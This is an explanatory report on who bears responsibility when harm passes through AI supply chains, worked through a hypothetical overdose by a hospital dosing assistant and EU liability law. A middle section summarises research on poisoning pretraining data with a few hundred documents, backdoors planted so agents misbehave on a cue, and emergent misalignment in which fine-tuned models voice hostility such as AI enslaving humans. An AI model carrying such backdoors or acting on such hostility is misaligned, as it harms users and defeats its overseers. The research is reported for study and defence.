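According to *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), a company can see only one or two steps along the chain, a limit known as the accountability horizon. The hospital knows the fine-tuner and may know whose model the assistant uses, but it may not know that the data suppliers exist.

Knowing which companies are involved would not be enough to assess the risks. Trainers and deployers each lack the other's knowledge, so Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no company can assess the risks reliably. The list of participants can also change from one use to the next, and the full list may become clear only afterwards. For example, if a camera system detects a face, it may send the picture to another company's recognition service, which has suppliers of its own.

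The paper based this argument on how cloud services work and did not measure what companies know. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, attributes the idea to interviews with practitioners, but Cobbe and colleagues did not conduct any. The review supports their main point and adds that a company testing its system for bias may find that another organisation holds the sensitive data it needs.

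*Position is Power* (2025) extends the argument to system prompts, the standing instructions that companies add to a model's input. Several companies in a chain can add their own, but each sees only what it wrote. A hospital could tell the dosing assistant to give every dose in milligrams without knowing that the fine-tuner had already told it to use millilitres. Testing might reveal the conflict, but the hospital could not read the instruction that caused it.

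Some companies can see more of the chain than others. Cobbe and colleagues note that large providers may appear at several points in one chain and can use their customers' data to test and improve their models. A company that trains a model and runs it for thousands of customers may hold records of what they ask it, although privacy rules may limit what its staff can read. "We could not have known" is therefore a weaker excuse for such a company than for a small data supplier that never hears from a hospital using the model.

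### Engineers who leave harm to somebody else

Some of what companies fail to see results from how they organise work. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. In most of the discussion of harm, they accepted that their systems might hurt people but thought it was the job of someone earlier or later in the chain to deal with it.

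One engineer compared his work to building a machine that makes pipes, which someone else might turn into gun barrels. Another, who had assembled translation demonstrations from existing components, thought that the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible for the translations, and that any engineer in the field would know about bias anyway. A student building cancer-detection software admitted that he did not know what the X-ray machine behind his data looked like. The technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with customers for him.

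The student lacked knowledge he needed, while the technical lead preferred to keep some distance from it. Widder and Nafus connect both with modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand all of them. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it can also make ignorance about customers look like good engineering. A company that works this way cannot fairly use the resulting ignorance as an excuse, at least if it could easily have found out.

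Some interviewees had found out what their customers wanted the technology for. Staff at the virtual-reality company had met most of its customers in person, though the technical lead said that this "doesn't scale". Another engineer watched a client's videos for a project called "object tracking", which showed garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would report them for taking breaks. Her team gave the project low priority until the client left.

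The interviews are better evidence of how engineers think about responsibility than of what companies know, because a sales manager or lawyer may have information that an engineer never receives. The sample was small and included only one woman, and the researchers recruited some participants through existing contacts. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Publicity about AI harms since then may have changed what engineers regard as their job, although the more recent review still describes responsibility as spread across many organisations.

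### What comes with a model or dataset

Companies that never meet can still pass on information with their products. Much of this information is missing on Hugging Face, a public hub that hosts more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of the models there declare their training data in the standard descriptive fields. Other models' training data may be described elsewhere, but someone who found wrong units in a public dataset would have no simple way to find every model trained on it.

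*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked items labelled as having a permissive licence, which allows almost any reuse on a few conditions.

| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Complete licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Valid copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

Well-known organisations did little better. Of 15 verified organisations with many followers, 12 included no licence text with any of their items. The applications came from GitHub, a site for sharing software, where developers evidently do include licence text. Adding a licence to a model is no harder, which suggests that the difference is mainly due to custom.

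A missing licence matters here because a copyright notice identifies a rights holder, whom an injured person may need to find. Licence audits do not check whether a model comes with test results, which would have been more useful than a licence to the fine-tuner in the dosing case. A complete set of documents would not have corrected the wrong units, though a note about the complaint could have led someone to check them.

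Poor records can affect a lot of software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced 6,999 popular models into 136,375 entries for software on GitHub, an average of about 19 per model. Participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) discussed recording where training data came from and storing digital fingerprints of the files. Such records would show which version of the dosing dialogues went into the assistant, but not whether anyone had checked the doses.

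### Contracts that separate control from risk

According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers usually sell AI services under standard contracts, at least to smaller customers, and do little to check who their customers are or what they intend. The providers disclaim legal responsibility for what happens when people use the service, but keep the right to change or withdraw it. A hospital that accepts such terms bears the risk of using a model that the provider can change without asking. In the mid-1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed much the same practice among sellers of ordinary software, who demanded strong property rights while denying liability for defects.

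There is less evidence about contracts than about licences. Cobbe and colleagues describe these terms as typical but do not count how often they appear, and a large hospital group may be able to negotiate better ones. Reed and colleagues add that commercial confidentiality probably explains why companies do not share what they know about risks. If so, better documentation forms will achieve little unless customers can insist on answers or the law requires them.

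Companies can use contracts to push responsibility upstream too. In a summary of the interview study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder notes that OpenAI disavowed accountability for the pay and conditions of workers who labelled traumatic material, on the grounds that it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor. Nike at first gave the same reason when it disavowed accountability for sweatshops.

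### What agents add

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps and can operate other software, which brings more companies into the chain. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that a trainer cannot fully anticipate risks that depend on where an agent works and what tools it later receives. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A single experiment proves little, but it illustrates why a trainer's own trial may not predict how a system will perform for a customer.

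Companies that train models are still best placed to deal with some risks. If a model tends to reproduce sensitive training data, for example, correcting the model is more reliable than expecting every downstream company to build its own filter.

An agent may also bring in participants that nobody at the deployer chose. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may recruit other agents, some of them untrustworthy. Attendees at the industry meeting were concerned about connectors that let agents fetch code and documents from internal systems, because the connectors expand the supply chain in ways that are hard to see. Suppose the dosing assistant could look up the strength of each medicine in an outside database. The database's operator would then be a fifth company whose mistake could cause an overdose, and the hospital might learn of its involvement only from the logs.

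Deployers have the formal power to switch an agent off, but they may struggle to use it in time. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) said deployers struggle to keep a human watching every agent and every decision. They were particularly worried about agents with permission to change records, since the damage may be impossible to undo. One insisted on human approval before an agent alters the settings of machinery.

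*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that records can support a decision about liability only if they show who controlled each part of the work, what evidence was available and when someone could have intervened. For example, a log that recorded every dose but not who had switched off the pharmacist's check would implicate the assistant but not the managers.

### Getting a harm put right

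Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. These responses require different kinds of knowledge and control, so the company best placed to provide one may be unable to provide another.

In the dosing case, the hospital can stop further overdoses by switching off the assistant, even without knowing what is wrong. Repairing it takes more cooperation, because someone has to trace the error to the dialogues, the supplier has to correct them, and the fine-tuner has to retrain the model. Tracing gets harder when one model's output becomes another's training data, which Hopkins and colleagues say is increasingly common. To get compensation, the patient has to find somebody to claim from, and the only company she has dealt with is the hospital.

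If one company owned the whole pipeline, it could make the repair itself and the patient would know whom to sue, but the company would also hold nearly all the evidence against it.

### Knowledge and control by role

Reed and colleagues suggest allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible. But often one party has the knowledge and another has the control. The data supplier knew about the complaint but could not switch off the assistant, while the hospital could switch it off but did not know about the complaint. A company that has knowledge but little control can reasonably be expected to warn others. One that has control but little knowledge can be expected to ask questions, test the system in its own setting and monitor it for problems.

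The table shows what each role can usually see and control, assuming that a different company holds each one. What a trainer can see and control depends heavily on whether it sells access to a model or releases the weights. This is one reason the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) advises policymakers to consider how companies release their systems.

| Role | Usually knows | Can test | Can change | Can stop after release |
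|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The data's origin, its own checks and customers' complaints | Its data, but rarely the finished system | Later versions of the data | New sales, but not the use of copies already sold |
| Trainer | The model's training and general weaknesses | The model on general tasks, but not in every setting | A model it runs itself; with released weights, only later versions | Access to a model it runs itself, but not copies of released weights |
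| Fine-tuner | The intended use, the data it added and what the trainer disclosed | The adapted model on the intended tasks | Its added data, instructions and safeguards | A service it runs itself, but not always a copy the customer holds |
| Deployer | Its staff, procedures, patients or customers, and incidents on site | The whole system in its own setting | Local settings, procedures and human checks | Its own use of the system, if it notices the problem |

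## Experiments on how faults pass from data to deployed models

A company that sees little of its supply chain can still learn from published research what tends to go wrong there. Researchers have deliberately put faults into training data and models, then checked whether the faults reached the finished system. Their results bear on causation, because only some faults survive the later steps, and on foreseeability, because a company can hardly call a risk unforeseeable once several teams have demonstrated it.

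### A few bad documents

Language models first learn from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of bad documents can affect even a large model. The team, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights in a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

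One hundred corrupted documents were not enough to produce the fault, but 250 produced it in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. In fine-tuning, the number of corrupted examples also mattered far more than their proportion, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

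Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It may not hold for honest mistakes either. The chosen phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so the clean text doesn't contradict what the planted documents teach, whereas a model trained on a dosing file with wrong units also sees correct doses elsewhere. The study therefore doesn't show that a supplier can safely make 250 errors or more. But it does undermine the excuse that a file was too small a part of the training data to matter.

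A fault in the data causes harm only if it survives the rest of the training, and results conflict on whether it does. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted faults during pretraining and then used only clean data to turn the models into software agents. The faults survived, especially in larger models. With one kind of cue, the largest model misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest on 13.1%. With another kind of cue, the largest model did so on only 10.5%. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the faults.

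In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival. Larger models retained less of the effect after the clean training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, with about 40% remaining in the smallest model and less than 15% in one about eleven times as large. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a clean later round of training deactivated a fault from an earlier one. The two teams planted different kinds of fault, which may explain why the results differ. Somebody therefore has to test the model in question before a trainer can assume that later training will remove the effects of bad data, or a claimant can assume that a known error in the data reached the product.

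Graf and colleagues also identified who controls each step between a web page and a training set. The site's owner decides whether outsiders can add text, whoever runs the web crawler decides what to collect, and the trainer decides what to filter out. In a simulation using an open dataset's filters, about 5.5% of the collected pages with planted text got through, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. The filters removed low-quality pages in general and hardly distinguished planted text from the rest, so a trainer that relies on such filters has not really checked for tampering.

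### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The trainer in the dosing case knew that fine-tuning can weaken a model's cautions. Researchers have reported this since at least 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues explain in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that even a small amount of harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

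In February 2025, researchers reported a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. In 20% of its answers it said something harmful or hostile, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

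Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The flaws alone therefore do not explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention implied by the examples matters, since an assistant looks malicious when it silently hands over dangerous code that the user did not request.

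Later studies show that the effect is real but erratic. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the original 20% came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%.

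Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relation with model size. Scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, though part of the highest score may reflect lost ability. The two studies used different data as well as different models, and these differences matter a great deal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that even the length of the training answers can determine whether a few good examples undo the damage.

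An erratic risk can still be foreseeable, because a fine-tuner only needs to know that its model might misbehave and that a test could reveal it. But the choice of test matters. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the standard eight questions, yet Domingues and colleagues measured a clear rise in discriminatory answers.

Some of the misbehaviour is predictable in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely questions resembled the training data inside the model before fine-tuning. Questions with a closer resemblance tended to get worse answers afterwards, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal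 activity before fine-tuning could predict its later scores.

The correlation is of limited use to a fine-tuner because it predicts which questions will get the worst answers, not whether the model will go wrong at all. Using it also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning causes this misbehaviour. One explanation is that it strengthens a "toxic persona" already in the model. Li and colleagues object that the internal pattern supposedly responsible differs between datasets. They also found that switching the training data between advice and program code, while keeping the content the same, cut the misbehaviour by about half. Whether a fine-tuner was careless depends less on which explanation is right than on whether a precaution was available.

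Schreiber and Goldstein call the misbehaviour avoidable rather than unforeseen. Their models learned most of the intended task before it appeared, and in five of the seven cases where it did, stopping the training early would have avoided it while preserving at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on a single model, though seven cases is also a small sample. Other remedies can make the problem harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three such remedies reduced the misbehaviour but left some of it hidden until a particular context appeared.

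The overdose in the dosing case was foreseeable without these findings, because fine-tuning is supposed to make a model reproduce what is in its data. Broader misbehaviour was less likely, because most of the dialogues were presumably sound. In one study that Betley and colleagues discuss, the model became misaligned only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code.

### Traits that pass through clean data

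Developers often train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to favour owls and then had it generate only number sequences. They discarded any other output and fine-tuned a student on the numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They call this subliminal learning and first reported it in 2025.

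Misalignment can also pass from teacher to student in this way. In another experiment, the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the student's training data, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. When they used correct, filtered solutions to school mathematics problems instead of numbers, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

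The effect appeared only when teacher and student had started as the same model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the two start with identical weights and the teacher changes slightly, a small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student in the same direction, whatever the output is about. A developer cannot work out from the theorem how large the effect will be in practice.

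The effect may often be small. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied mainly two small open models. They found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model instead of its original weights. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights, and usually also when the model's standing instructions differed from those in training. However, the effect is most reliable in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

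Suppose the second data supplier in the dosing case had generated its dialogues with a model that tended to play down side effects, and the fine-tuner happened to use the same base model. Every dialogue could be accurate and the assistant might still acquire the tendency. The supplier would then have contributed to any resulting harm, even though no inspection of its file would reveal a fault. Blaming the supplier would be unfair unless it had known of the tendency or concealed where the dialogues came from. A simple precaution for the fine-tuner is to ask which model generated the data.

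### Leaving dangerous material out

A trainer that releases a model's weights cannot stop other people from fine-tuning away its safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests the effect of removing dangerous material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. The researchers filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what was left. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed material, far more than models whose safeguards were added later, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt.

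So a trainer that releases weights can no longer say that nothing it does will survive once others have the model, at least where the danger depends on specialised knowledge. This kind of filtering would not have helped in the dosing case, because it removes topics and a dosing assistant needs to know about doses. A filter can recognise medical text without recognising that a number should be in milligrams. The wrong units also entered during fine-tuning, after the trainer had finished its part.

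### Tracing an answer to its data

Training-data attribution applies the ordinary test of causation to a single training example by estimating how a model's output would have changed if the developer had left that example out.

The obvious way to measure a document's effect on a model is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Training is partly random, so one comparison proves little. For one such check, *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 examples in a dataset of 1,024. Examples can also interact, so a complete answer requires trying every combination. According to *Bergson* (2026), calculating the exact Shapley value of each of *n* examples, a measure of its effect across all combinations, would take 2ⁿ training runs, or more than a billion for 30 examples.

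Practical methods therefore use approximations. Many calculate which way a training example pushed the model's weights, and whether moving them that way makes the disputed answer more likely. In the dosing case, documents that pushed the model towards the wrong dose would score high.

To test how accurate these scores are, researchers retrain a model on random subsets of its data and compare the actual results with the predicted ones. The usual measure is a rank correlation, where 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order and 0 means it did no better than chance. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a version that retrains several times on each subset to average out the randomness. These tests can take hundreds of training runs, which is not feasible for the largest models. *Bergson* offers substitutes, such as a collection of invented facts for which the researchers know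 which documents teach which fact. A good score on invented facts is encouraging, but it does not give a court an error rate for a disputed medical answer from a commercial model.

Repetition also makes attribution harder. *Bergson*'s approximations assume that the effect of removing several documents is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. But if 200 dialogues in the dosing file contain the same wrong units, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though together they caused the overdose. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant and distracting documents both make attribution less accurate. Its remedy is to score individual words or parts of words and combine only the highest scores.

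However, a court will usually need to know only which supplier was responsible, not which document, and that can be much easier to establish. The fine-tuner bought dialogues from two suppliers, so it could train four versions of the assistant: with both files, with each file alone, and with neither. Training each version ten times would take 40 fine-tuning runs, a small fraction of the cost of pretraining a large model. If the wrong dose appeared only when the first supplier's file was included, that would be strong evidence that the file had caused it.

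This works only if somebody has kept both files, the training settings and the original base model. A trainer that withdraws an old model may destroy the best evidence of how a customer's data changed it. The patient cannot do this herself because she has neither the data nor the model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) investigates methods that need less access, but a court order to preserve and test the model would probably help her more.

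### Tracing a model to its parent

An injured person may first have to prove that a product was built on a particular trainer's model. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a derived model tends to answer like its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this similarity to test for descent. The tester gives the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often they agree. Unrelated models sometimes agree by chance, so the tester also measures how often the suspect model agrees with a set of control models. Agreement with the possible parent counts as evidence of descent only if it is clearly higher than agreement with the controls.

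Such evidence can weaken when a company adapts the model or gives it new instructions. *Stemma* (2026) tries to avoid this by sorting a model's outputs into a limited set of decisions, so that differences in wording matter less, and reports a more consistent separation between related and unrelated models. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words that two models favour internally while they process 250 fixed questions. Its results fit documented family relationships, but it does not claim to show exact ancestry, which it says outputs cannot reliably establish. Investigators who can compare the models' weights may be able to reconstruct a whole family tree of fine-tuned models.

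A derivation test could show that the hospital assistant was built on the trainer's model, even if the trainer denied it. It would not show that the trainer had done anything wrong, since many harmless products may be built on the same model. The test can also help in disputes about generated data. If it shows that the teacher and student models are unrelated, subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for the student's behaviour.

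### What a company should have known, and when

Publication dates are useful evidence of what was foreseeable because hindsight cannot change them. The table lists the main risks and when researchers reported them.

| Risk | Reported | Reasonable precaution | What may still be impossible to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning weakens safeguards | By 2023 | The trainer warns customers, and the fine-tuner repeats the safety tests | Which examples weakened them |
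| Narrow training causes misbehaviour elsewhere | February 2025 | The fine-tuner tests the model outside its intended field and compares earlier versions | Why one model is affected and another is not |
| Traits pass through generated data | 2025 | The supplier discloses which model generated the data, and the fine-tuner asks | Where in the file the trait is |
| A few hundred corrupted documents are enough | October 2025 | The trainer checks the sources of its data and does not rely on dilution | Whether a fault is waiting for an unknown cue |

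Publication is better evidence of negligence than of recklessness, because it shows what a competent company could have learned, not what anyone there knew. What a company should have learned also depends on its role. Trainers can be expected to follow research on training, and some of these findings have reached a wider audience. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report highlighted the 250-document result. A small data supplier may never have heard of emergent misalignment, but it does not need to read research papers to know that it should answer a complaint about wrong units.

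The fine-tuner is in between. A company that sells a medical assistant has chosen to fine-tune models as a trade, so by 2023 it should have known to repeat the safety tests, even if the trainer's documentation did not mention the problem. That does not excuse the trainer, which could easily have warned every customer. If the fine-tuner had run sensible tests and still missed a hidden fault, as it might have missed the ones Hu and colleagues planted, it would be hard to call the company careless.

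A hospital can reasonably leave most of this research to its suppliers. But the experiments show that a model can pass its tests and still contain a fault, which makes it harder to justify removing the pharmacist's check. A pharmacist can catch a tenfold overdose without knowing whether the error came from a data file, a teacher model or a typing mistake.

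## How statutes and tort rules divide duties and damages

Legislatures can decide in advance who must carry out the checks meant to prevent an overdose and, separately, who pays the patient if those checks fail. The European Union has laws of both kinds. California and Colorado have made narrower changes, and ordinary tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injuries, governs much of the rest.

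### Duties by role in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties by role, whether or not anyone is harmed. The heaviest duties fall on the provider of a "high-risk" system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. Deployers have lighter duties, and trainers of general-purpose models have separate ones. The dosing assistant would probably be high-risk, because software that recommends treatment usually counts as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment.

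| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties | Do they address its fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | None of its own | Possibly a written agreement with the fine-tuner | Only indirectly |
| Trainer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do | Probably |
| Fine-tuner | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the training data, test the system, write instructions | Yes |
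| Hospital | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it | Yes, if the instructions required a pharmacist's check |

The Act makes the fine-tuner responsible for data quality. This is reasonable because the fine-tuner knows what the data are for, but the supplier received the complaint about wrong units. A provider must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies models, tools, services or components for its system, setting out the information and technical access the provider will receive. That list of supplies does not mention data, so a data supplier could argue that it need not sign an agreement. Either way, the innocent second supplier faces little risk, because the Act could at most require it to agree to share information.

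Trainers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Kochetkov (2026, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*) points out that this summary is the only routine source of information for authors who want to know whether a trainer respected their wishes. The summary would not help the injured patient, because the wrong units entered during fine-tuning.

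Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that duties based on disclosure can solve the problem of many hands. They also argue that the Act assumes clear roles and risks that stay fairly stable after release, which is less true of AI agents. Many agents are not classified as high-risk systems, because the classification depends largely on intended use. Most of the duties in the table might therefore not apply to a general office agent, even when a nurse asks it about a dose.

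### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that answers questions about visiting hours and reconfigures it to recommend doses. The hospital becomes the provider of that system in place of the chatbot's maker. In the original dosing case, the fine-tuner is the provider from the start because it developed the assistant. The hospital in that case probably remains a deployer, since it changed its own procedure and not the software.

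Amendments adopted in 2026 specify that the chatbot's maker must still give the new provider technical documentation, warnings about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The trainer in the dosing case withheld this kind of information.

However, the duty does not apply if the original provider "has clearly specified" that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. It would be unfair to make a chatbot company support a medical use it had refused to allow. But any seller can put that prohibition in its standard contract, and a hospital that ignores it has all of a provider's duties without the information it needs to perform them.

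### A third of the original compute

A company that modifies a general-purpose model may also become the provider of a new model. In July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission set the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The new provider's duties then cover only its modification.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and word fragments that the model processes. Suppose the trainer's model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 7 trillion tokens:

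- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations
- Threshold: one third of that ≈ 9.8 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning on 100,000 dialogues of 500 tokens each, three times over (150 million tokens): 6 × 70 billion × 150 million = 6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The fine-tuner's compute is about 1/15,600 of the threshold. If the fine-tuner does not know how much compute the trainer used, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The fine-tuner's compute is far below both figures.

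Compute is a poor measure of danger. Training on the dosing file takes the same amount of compute whether the units are right or wrong, and even a small fine-tuning job can lead to emergent misalignment. Compute is a better measure of how far a company has gone towards building a new model.

That may be enough for the rule's purpose, which is to decide who has to document a general-purpose model, not who pays for an overdose. Companies can work out whether the rule applies to them before they start. A lower threshold would impose a trainer's paperwork on thousands of small firms. The fine-tuner in the dosing case already has stricter duties as the provider of a high-risk system.

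The rule leaves a gap where the final use is not high-risk. If a company uses a little fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards and sells the result for casual conversation, nobody has to document the altered model, although the trainer has documented the original. A trigger based on behaviour, such as failing safety tests that the original passed, would correspond more closely to the danger. But companies would have to run the tests to find out whether the rule applied to them.

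### What applies at the end of 2026

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. As a medical device, the dosing assistant would probably fall under the later date. Article 25 belongs to the same set of rules, so it has little practical effect until then.

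According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties were delayed because the technical standards and the national bodies that are supposed to assess systems were late. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product-safety law gives equal or better protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited, possibly before they take effect.

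The Act's bans already apply, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* lists new bans from 2 December 2026 on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Trainers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. So for now, the trainer has more duties under the Act than the fine-tuner or the hospital, though both are closer to the patient. Medical device law and negligence law still apply to both.

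### Who is liable for a defective product

None of these duties gives the patient any money, but the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets her claim compensation without proving that anybody was careless. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to govern older products.

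Software counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. An assistant that recommends ten times the right dose clearly fails that standard, so the fine-tuner would be liable.

The trainer would be liable as a component maker only if the model itself was defective and made the assistant defective. The patient could argue that a model sold for fine-tuning should come with a warning that its safety reminders may weaken. The trainer could reply that the fault lay in how the fine-tuner designed the assistant, which is a defence for component makers.

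Data suppliers have a better defense, because their data may not count as a product or a component. The directive's introduction states that "information is not" a product, and gives media files and e-books as examples. A file of dosing dialogues seems to be information. But components can be intangible, and the directive treats a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product. A live database of drug strengths might therefore count as a component when a one-off file of dialogues does not, although the same error in either could cause the same overdose. If the file does not count, the supplier that ignored the complaint escapes this form of liability, and the patient would have to prove negligence under national law. The second supplier is not liable either way, because its data were not defective.

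The hospital is not a manufacturer unless it built the assistant itself. Its decision to switch off the pharmacist's check does not reduce what the fine-tuner owes the patient. A criminal court, by contrast, might treat that decision as breaking the chain of causation.

The directive also answers Matthias's argument about machines that learn, at least for compensation. A manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. A company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in the manual or by disclaiming liability in its terms of service.

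A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also becomes a manufacturer, but it can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not change. The original manufacturer's control includes authorising or consenting to a modification. A trainer that runs customers' fine-tuning on its own machines may therefore find it harder to avoid liability for the result than one that released the weights and had no further contact with the customer. That seems fair, because the trainer running the service could test the modified model or refuse to host it.

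The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the destruction of private data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. The patient can claim for the overdose, but patients whose records leaked from the same assistant would have to rely on other laws.

### Proving it

The patient still has to show that the assistant was defective and that the defect harmed her. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

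- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and even to compile documents that do not yet exist. If the company fails to disclose evidence, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Lacking a log that the law requires is one such breach.
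- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind that such defects typically cause.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Machine learning is one of the directive's examples.

The fair-trial objection to Winter's presumption about military programmers is weaker here because the company can rebut any of these presumptions and faces damages rather than prison. The presumptions also depend on something the claimant has shown or the company has failed to do.

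These rules also give companies less to gain from not knowing about a defect. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but this is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what its own staff knew. A fine-tuner could not use this defence for wrong units in a file that it could have checked. The defence might work for a hidden fault that no available test would have revealed, unless the country concerned has abolished it for that kind of product.

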